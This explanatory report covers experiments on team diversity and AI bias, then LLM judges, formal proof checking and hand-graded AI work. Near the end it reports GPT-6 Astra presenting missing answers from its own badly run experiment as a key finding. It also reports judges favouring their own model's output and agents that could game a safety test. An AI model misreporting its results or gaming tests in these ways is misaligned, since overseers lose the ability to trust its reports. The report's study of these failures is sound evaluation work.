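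About 80% of the programmers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The others were freelancers with more experience. Of the whole group, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were White, 15% were Indian and about 5% were Black or Latino.

The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one of four conditions:

- biased training data;
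- representative training data;
- biased data with a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- biased data with the reminder and a short, plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for *Biased Programmers?*, the biased sample favoured people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths, so an algorithm could learn from it that women score lower than they really do. The researchers also randomised the incentives by varying the accuracy students had to reach and the extra credit they could earn.

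Cowgill and colleagues measured bias by comparing the algorithms' predictions with the real scores. They also checked whether the predictions differed between applicants who were identical except for gender.

Biased training data was the main cause of biased predictions. Programmers who had better data worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. The one-third figure is the only effect size in the four-page workshop paper, which describes its other results in words.

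The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Programmers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, though they may have been more skilled to begin with. Most of those given the paper didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who got only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or programmers with less implicit bias wrote less biased code. They measured implicit bias with a psychological test of how strongly people associate gender with careers. The comparison by sex is more informative than the one by minority status because the study included over 100 women. It included only about 20 Black or Latino programmers, spread across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a difference for them. In the EquityMedQA study, reviewers'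 backgrounds did affect how much bias they reported, but they were judging finished answers, not building a system.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, initially misreported this result under a headline saying that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected the headline and the text, though the page's address still contains the old headline. The corrected story says that individuals were about equally biased whatever their race or gender. But it still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which goes beyond what the experiment found.

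### Different mistakes can share the same bias

Cowgill and colleagues did find the difference VentureBeat was referring to. Two men's algorithms were more likely to make similar errors. Because the errors of a man's algorithm and a woman's were uncorrelated, averaging their predictions gave a more accurate result than averaging the predictions of two men's algorithms.

To see how this works, suppose that each algorithm is typically off by 10 points. If two algorithms' errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average will typically be off by 8.9 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, it will be off by 7.1. (The 0.6 is invented, since the workshop paper gives no correlations.)

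More accurate predictions aren't necessarily less biased. Suppose two algorithms learned from the same skewed data, and both score a woman five points below an otherwise identical man. Their average will also score her five points lower. If women's algorithms are no less biased than men's, replacing one of two male programmers with a woman will make the average more accurate but won't narrow the typical gap between men's and women's scores.

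The reason for the correlation is also unclear. Men may have favoured the same techniques, in which case an employer could get the same benefit by asking two men to use different ones. Most participants were also doing homework for the same course, and students who swapped ideas with friends of their own sex would have made similar errors, though the researchers took steps against cheating. This finding especially needs to be replicated because the public part of Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's plan includes a comparison between men and other programmers but nothing about correlated errors.

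### What programmers working alone can't show

The programmers never worked together, and the "teams" were only averages that the researchers calculated afterwards. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, object that this design removed most of the ways diversity could help. The researchers had already chosen what to predict, how to measure success and which variables to use, and had obscured the variables' names, so the programmers had no opportunity to question these choices. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many programmers work under similar limits in real jobs.

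Diversity can help a group because people with different lives often know different things. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also describe a benefit that requires people to work together but doesn't depend on their knowing different things. People who look alike tend to assume they think alike, so they leave things unsaid and hesitate to disagree. In a mixed group, people expect differences and are more likely to share what they know and question what they hear.

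The choice of what to predict can matter more than the code. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe a health care algorithm that used patients' costs to measure their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on treating them, and the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Even flawless code and complete patient data would not have fixed this unless someone had questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict.

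### The experiment on software requirements

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied the stage of development at which people decide which features to prioritise. They gave 27 pairs of software students about an hour to prioritise 24 proposed features for an AI system that would help a bank approve loans. Three reviewers had agreed beforehand that eight of the features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight did neither. One of the proposed features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

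Each pair discussed the features and rated them from 1 (very low priority, or do not build) to 4 (high priority). An error meant giving a fair feature a 1 or an unfair feature a 4. Thirteen pairs had at least one LGBTQ member:

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
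| Errors (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs made fewer errors on average, but two more errors in total among the 13 pairs would have given them the higher average. The published figures also don't quite add up, because subtracting each group's correct and middling ratings from 16 leaves 2.23 errors for the diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others, which reverses the order. With a gap this small, one misplaced rating can change which group appears to have made fewer errors.

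The diverse pairs rejected about one more of the eight unfair features than the other pairs did, which is a clearer difference. But the other pairs gave top priority to more of the fair features, so neither group did better on both. Magalhães and colleagues thought the sample was too small for significance tests and presented the results as trends, although they gave the paper a much more confident title.

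The way the researchers grouped the pairs causes further problems. They formed the pairs at random, and after the task each student privately filled in a form about gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background. The researchers then chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because this gave two groups of similar size. They had a good ethical reason to ask only afterwards, since students shouldn't have to disclose their orientation to take part. But comparing the pairs by gender or race might have given a different result, and the two groups may also have differed in those traits. A pair counted as diverse even if both members were LGBTQ, so the study can't separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of LGBTQ students' own views.

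The students' comments suggest a difference in emphasis. Diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion, while the other pairs wrote more about balancing fairness with profit and the law. But their comments overlapped considerably. One diverse pair looked for features that would reduce the bank's risks and increase its profit, and one of the other pairs wrote about respecting human rights.

### Evidence from working AI teams

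Evidence from professional AI teams is mostly self-reported. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people on four AI projects at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. It identifies six roles for diversity, including more perspectives for spotting bias, more empathy for users and broader thinking about problems. The interviews suggest how diversity might help, but the researchers did not measure bias in any of the systems. They also chose the projects partly because people were available and willing to talk.

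*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another case study of AI practitioners, lists a team of people with similar backgrounds as one warning sign of bias. Other signs involve data, requirements and testing. One practitioner observed that a team can easily overlook missing identity fields in a form if the company has no policy on software bias and does not test for fairness. A written policy could therefore catch some of the problems that people hope a diverse team will notice.

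*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) offers indirect evidence about who chooses which problems in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Women were 34.7% of the researchers working on fairness-related topics and 17.8% of those working on other topics. Women may be more interested in fairness, be steered towards it by colleagues, or find it easier to get ahead there.

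Research on AI bias covers a narrow range of problems. Of 189 papers reviewed in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), 79.9% covered gender, 30.2% race or ethnicity and 13.2% nationality. *Whose fairness?* (2026), an analysis of 692 publications, found that a few countries, led by the United States, dominate the research, and raises the concern that methods developed there may not work elsewhere. A team in San Francisco could be evenly mixed by sex and race and still overlook a problem that mainly affects people in Nepal.

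### Diversity and team performance in general

Researchers have studied diversity in many other kinds of teams, and the average effects on performance are tiny. Gugushvili, Fernandez and colleagues summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by van Dijk and colleagues for ScienceForWork. It found that subjective ratings of team performance had a correlation of −0.05 with demographic diversity and 0.04 with job-related diversity, such as differences in training or function. Objective measures, such as the number of questions a team answered correctly, showed no such difference between the two kinds of diversity. More recent pooled estimates are slightly positive for both kinds but still below 0.1.

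A correlation of −0.05 is close to no relationship. If ratings and diversity both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average diversity has about a 48% chance of getting an above-average rating, compared with 50% if diversity made no difference.

An average effect near zero can result from larger positive and negative effects that offset each other. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analysed 406 effects from 38,304 teams to test the idea that demographic diversity helps teams exchange information but also makes people divide one another into "us" and "them". They found that members of more diverse teams did divide one another in this way more.

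Diversity is more likely to help with complex, creative work than with tasks that have fixed steps, according to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga. It also helps more when power is fairly evenly distributed and leaders support people from under-represented groups. They cite experiments in which mixed groups solved problems better but felt less comfortable and less sure of their answers. A manager who judges teams by how smoothly their meetings go could therefore underrate a mixed team that does better work.

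None of this research measures bias in AI systems, but it suggests looking for an effect in open-ended tasks that people usually discuss, such as deciding what a health care algorithm should predict. Cowgill and colleagues' homework assignment was neither open-ended nor discussed. The most useful missing experiment would randomly assign programmers to diverse or homogeneous teams, let them choose the data and what to predict, and measure the bias of the finished systems.

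### Other ways to reduce bias

A company that mainly wants less biased AI has more direct options than changing whom it hires. Representative training data has the best experimental support, since Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias. Representative data would not have fixed the health care algorithm, because the problem there was the choice of target. Collecting more data can also do harm. West and colleagues describe a project that took transgender YouTubers' videos without their consent to train software to recognise the faces of people who were transitioning.

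Testing a system separately on each group can expose a fault whatever its cause. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 20% of Black faces and 1% of all others. On a test set with 7% Black faces, its overall error rate is only 2.3%, which looks excellent until someone separates the results by group. But someone has to decide which groups to test and find enough examples of each. Buolamwini and Gebru found the high error rate for darker-skinned women by testing skin colour and gender together on a more balanced set of photographs they had assembled. Both are Black women, which may be why they thought to check. This is probably the best-known example of people from a different background choosing a different problem, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

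Consulting the people a system affects can show that a problem needs a different kind of solution. Uber's face recognition security check locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. Better face recognition would have been one remedy, but West and colleagues suggest that another way to verify accounts might be better. The drivers could have told Uber this. No workforce includes every group that its products reach, but a company can consult the specific people affected. It can also ignore what they say, though, whereas an employee with enough authority can stop a launch.

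If a company can afford only one of these measures at first, separate testing is probably the best choice, because it will also show whether later changes to the data or the team have worked.

### The argument from fair opportunity

A simpler argument for a diverse workforce is that capable people should have a fair chance at good jobs. This would hold even if diversity had no effect on AI bias. West and colleagues consider the harm to excluded workers a sufficient reason to act. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against valuing diversity only for its effect on performance, because this makes people from marginalised groups justify their presence by showing that it brings benefits, which nobody asks of the majority.

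Some evidence suggests that opportunities are unequal. In *Decoding Gender Bias* (2024), Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre analysed 60,000 mock video interviews on a platform for software engineers. Women's average ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. If an employer set a pass mark that 10% of men reached, about 8% of women would reach it, assuming that both groups' ratings follow bell curves with the same spread. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, but the study's results point to personal interaction as an important part of the explanation.

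Employers often blame a shortage of qualified applicants. West and colleagues doubt this. They point out that in 2016, when Facebook's head of diversity emphasised the need for better public education, 91 large technology companies in Silicon Valley hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook did.

People who agree that everyone should have a fair chance can still disagree about what employers should do. Some would only remove unfair barriers, such as biased interviews or recruitment limited to elite universities. West and colleagues would go further and tie executives' pay to the hiring and retention of under-represented groups. Experiments on biased code can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what employers owe applicants and employees.

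## Automated judges, and outputs that experts cannot read in full

An organisation won't have enough experts to read everything its AI systems produce. Many developers now leave part of the checking to LLM judges, language models that score outputs in place of human reviewers. Some outputs are also too long or too advanced for any expert to read in full, so people have to find something smaller to check.

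### Why experts hand over some of the work

Detailed tests need far more verdicts than experts have time to give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 LLMs on the records of 405 patients with a cancer that starts behind the nose. Their rubric has 17,688 criteria, each tied to one patient at one point in the treatment. This detail is useful because it reveals differences between tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 for its decisions about diagnosis but only 54.2 for working out how far the cancer had spread.

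A physician who needed 30 seconds per criterion would take 147 hours, almost four working weeks, to mark one model's outputs. At $100 an hour, that would cost nearly $15,000. When an LLM does the marking, as in the NOHARM benchmark, testing a large model costs a few hundred dollars at most.

New models also arrive quickly. On October 26, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published hand-marked results for the leading models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. By the time it published its next set about three weeks later, both models had successors.

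### Building and testing a judge

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, built a judge for an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about surgery at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They worked in five steps:

1. They set out the rules for a verdict. A reviewer first decides whether the assistant should answer the question at all, and then whether its answer was accurate, complete and safe. If the question is about something like insurance, the assistant should decline.
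2. They turned the rules into instructions for an LLM, with examples and tie-breakers. The judge also received approved clinical guidance to compare each answer with.
3. Two physicians put 132 invented questions to the assistant. Where the judge's verdicts differed from the physicians', the researchers revised its instructions.
4. Physicians labelled 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two of them labelled each exchange separately and then settled any disagreement, with a third physician if necessary.
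5. The judge scored the same exchanges, with no further changes to its instructions.

The last two steps need new exchanges because researchers who keep revising a judge's instructions can fit it to the quirks of one set of labels.

The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories for 93.1% of the exchanges (a kappa of 0.85). Reduced to right and wrong answers, the results were:

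| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: right | 878 | 50 |
| Physicians: wrong | 35 | 322 |

The physicians rated 72.2% of the assistant's answers correct, and the automated judge rated 71.1% correct. The figures are close partly because the judge made mistakes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the total but don't cancel out for an individual patient. The judge passed 35 of the 357 wrong answers, so about one in 26 of the answers it passed was wrong.

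### Is a judge as good as a physician?

Experts disagree with one another too, so researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, does well by this comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did the physicians' agreement with one another. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44, even though physicians gave that verdict 77% of the time.

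Borgohain and Mariathas cite similar results from other studies. In one, LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general questions, about as often as people agreed with one another. In another, a panel of LLMs was slightly more consistent with clinicians than the clinicians were among themselves (0.47 versus 0.43, where 1 is perfect).

Matching the physicians' level of agreement is a modest achievement when they often disagree, and a judge that matches it can still make a different kind of mistake. Over thousands of verdicts, one physician's strictness partly offsets another's leniency. A single judge that fails to detect missing referrals will fail to detect them in every output, and a developer who uses its scores to choose between models may pick one that leaves referrals out.

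Agreement also depends on which outputs the researchers choose. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 38.5% of cases involving the responses they rated lowest, but on 1.9% of cases involving responses that nearly always passed. A judge tested mainly on obvious cases will look better than one tested on borderline cases, where people most need help.

### The Polish examination

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment, and to pass they need 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official jury and an LLM judge running on GPT-4o both marked the three drafts. The LLM judge had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

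| Draft by | Jury's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The jury failed all three drafts, but GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. It also hardly distinguished the worst draft from the other two. Their marks differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the jury gave each draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. The drafts cited provisions that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points, and GPT-4.1's draft analysed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The jury's and GPT-4o's marks were much closer on language and style.

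The jurors, too, at first took the drafts for valid judgments because they were so fluent, but found the faults on closer reading. Karp and colleagues report that the jurors said GPT-4.1's draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully."

The study tested one judge, running on a 2024 model, on three drafts, which is too little evidence to estimate how often LLM judges fail. The jurors probably knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made them stricter, but strictness doesn't explain the non-existent provisions. The Mayo researchers had adjusted their judge using their 132 questions, but Karp and colleagues didn't adjust theirs using drafts that jurors had already marked. Even a few such drafts would probably have exposed the problem. Software that looks up each cited provision, like the citation-checking agents for court filings, could have caught the invented ones without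 any legal judgement.

The Mayo judge also had an easier task. It compared short answers with approved guidance and put each into one of four categories, while GPT-4o had to assess a long chain of legal reasoning. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

### Judging research proposals

Some work has no approved guidance or answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, using experienced researchers' opinions as the reference standard. An LLM wrote the proposals. Researchers in groups of four scored them individually, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

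At first, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. It was 68% among the revised opinions they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

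The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even this result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question, while guessing would have got about nine right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question, which might explain the low score on those 18.

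Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could still be right. But anyone who wanted to replace these researchers with a model would have no evidence that it shares their judgement, even on the pairs where their preferences were clearest.

### When the judge shares the system's mistakes

A judge can miss an error because it has the same gap in knowledge as the system it is checking. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers. A judge that misses 20% of them at random lets 20 through. But if 50 of the wrong answers come from false information the system's model learned in training, and the judge runs on the same model, it will probably pass all 50 and 20% of the rest, letting 60 through.

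At the Mayo Clinic, the assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge marked 372 answers as wrong and the physicians marked 357, so the judge was not lenient overall. The approved guidance may have helped, because the judge could check an answer against a text instead of relying on the model's general knowledge. When no guidance applied, the judge could fall back on that knowledge. The assistant and the judge seem most likely to share mistakes in those exchanges, so it would be useful to count the errors the judge missed there separately.

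Self-preference is a different fault, in which a judge overrates its own model's work. In Epoch AI's November tests of LLMs on its own staff's tasks, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLM judges were biased towards text written by LLMs. Their own judge, GPT-4o, gave Claude's draft two more marks than GPT-4.1's, so it showed no sign of favouring its maker's models, though it overrated all three drafts.

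Researchers can measure self-preference by having experts and the judge mark the same mix of human and AI work. If experts give the human work 80 and the model's work 70, while the judge gives them 75 and 85, the judge has shifted the comparison by 20 points in the model's favour. Neither the Mayo judge nor the Polish one marked any work by people, so those studies couldn't detect a general preference for AI writing.

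A judge from another company should reduce both problems but won't remove them, because LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text, and two LLMs are more likely to make the same wrong diagnosis than an LLM and a doctor are.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof too long for anyone to read in full, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. At ten seconds a line, an AI-written proof of 17 million lines would take a person over 47,000 hours to read, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

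Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. Unlike an LLM judge, it doesn't estimate whether an argument looks right, so fluent writing can't influence it. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

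The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Take, for example, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Some of the zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2.

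A small mistake in translating this into Lean could change what a proof proves. For example, the simplest formula for the zeta function is an infinite sum, which gives a finite value only when the real part of the input is greater than 1. Someone who accidentally limited the formal statement to that region could easily prove that every zero in it has a real part of 1/2, because the region contains no zeros. The checker would accept the proof, even though it would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

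People also have to confirm that the proof doesn't rely on axioms added for convenience, and that the checking program works, which is one reason to run independent checks. All this is much less work than reading the proof, because the statement and the definitions behind it are short by comparison. An expert can therefore check what is being proved and let the computer check the argument.

A checked proof may not show mathematicians why the result is true. To understand why, they need an argument short enough to read.

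### Why medicine and law have no such checker

Computers can already check a few professional questions in much the same way. Thomas and colleagues report that companies in shipping widely use software that applies the international rules on dangerous goods to a consignment, for example to determine whether two substances must travel apart. But this software answers only questions in a fixed format, and people have to update it every time the international rules change.

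The code changes every two years, and for one year in each cycle the old and new versions are both valid. In 2027, for example, shippers will be able to follow either the current version or its successor. A checker therefore needs to know which version applies, unlike someone checking a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't change.

Karp and colleagues built a similar check for the procedural side of Polish appeals. An LLM extracted facts such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid, and ordinary code then calculated whether the appeal had arrived on time. If the LLM extracted the wrong date, the result could be wrong even though the code worked correctly. On 101 test cases, GPT-4.1 extracted individual facts with an average accuracy of about 98%. But each case had 16 facts, so if the mistakes were independent, about a quarter of the cases would contain at least one.

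This is the same weakness as a faulty formal statement in Lean, but harder to avoid. A mathematician states the problem once, while a lawyer or doctor has to put new facts into precise terms for every case. Some of the facts may be missing or disputed. A patient may forget to mention a drug, and two witnesses may remember a meeting differently.

Even with complete facts, the rules often don't determine the answer. A computer can check that a dose is below the limit for a patient's weight and kidney function, but whether an 85-year-old should have an operation depends on uncertain estimates of risk and on what the patient wants. A statute may require "reasonable" care without defining it, so lawyers have to argue from earlier cases that only partly resemble the present one. Formal rules could settle such a dispute only if someone first decided what counts as reasonable, which is what the lawyers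 disagree about.

Some research falls between these extremes, because people can test the result without judging the argument. Anthropic has used AI agents to look for ways of correcting faults in other models, such as deception, and standard tests to measure whether the corrections work. Its researchers consider this safer to automate than work that is hard to supervise, where, according to an argument they cite by Bowkis and colleagues (2026), flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass. An objective test still has to measure the right thing. An agent that tries many corrections against the same test may find one that raises the score without making the model safer in other situations, so someone also has to check how the model behaves in those situations.

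### Grading AI on real work

Where researchers have neither a formal checker nor a reliable automated judge, they can still have people grade the work by hand. Epoch AI did this with tasks that its staff do regularly, such as coding, designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the criteria for human employees' work. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing score, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

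In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check how the experiment worked could easily have mistaken this for a discovery.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

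Benchmarks may have missed this difference because their designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather background information and decide what matters. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A company choosing between the two models would have learned little from the index, although the 17-point gap comes from one organisation's work and standards and might be smaller or larger elsewhere.

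Hand grading can also show when a task no longer needs a person. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

### A sample for calibration, or a reader for every output?

One view is that experts should mark a small sample and developers should use it to calibrate automatic judges, which then mark the rest. The Mayo results support this approach for measuring a system's accuracy. After physicians labelled 1,285 exchanges, the judge's estimate of the assistant's accuracy differed from theirs by only about one percentage point. The judge could score another 100,000 exchanges overnight, and the physicians could use their sample to correct its estimate. A hospital would then notice a fall in quality much sooner than if it waited for physicians to read everything.

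The opposing view is that an expert must read every output that could seriously affect someone. Karp and colleagues argue that being right on average isn't enough in law, where each decision has to be right. At the error rates in the Mayo study, the judge would pass about 2,700 wrong answers in 100,000 exchanges. A patient who followed one of them could take the wrong medicine before surgery, even if the answers were accurate on average.

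Physicians who saw CORA's wrong answers usually gave a wrong final answer themselves, which counts against this second view's assumption that an expert who reads an output will catch the error. Requiring experts to read every output also leaves them less time for the ones that most need careful reading.

The case for calibration is strong when the judge is scoring a whole system, provided that experts have tested it on the same kind of work. Judging individual outputs requires more caution. If physicians had read only the 372 answers that the Mayo judge marked as wrong, they would have read 29% of the exchanges and seen 90% of the wrong answers. That may be acceptable when the usual mistake is an incomplete reply about when to shower after surgery. If a mistake could kill someone and no formal checker exists, a physician should also read the answers that the judge passes.

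A calibration sample also goes out of date. The Mayo figures describe how well one judge recognised one assistant's mistakes. If the hospital moved the assistant to a newer model, the assistant's mistakes might become rarer but harder to spot. Physicians would then have to label a new sample before anyone could rely on the judge again.
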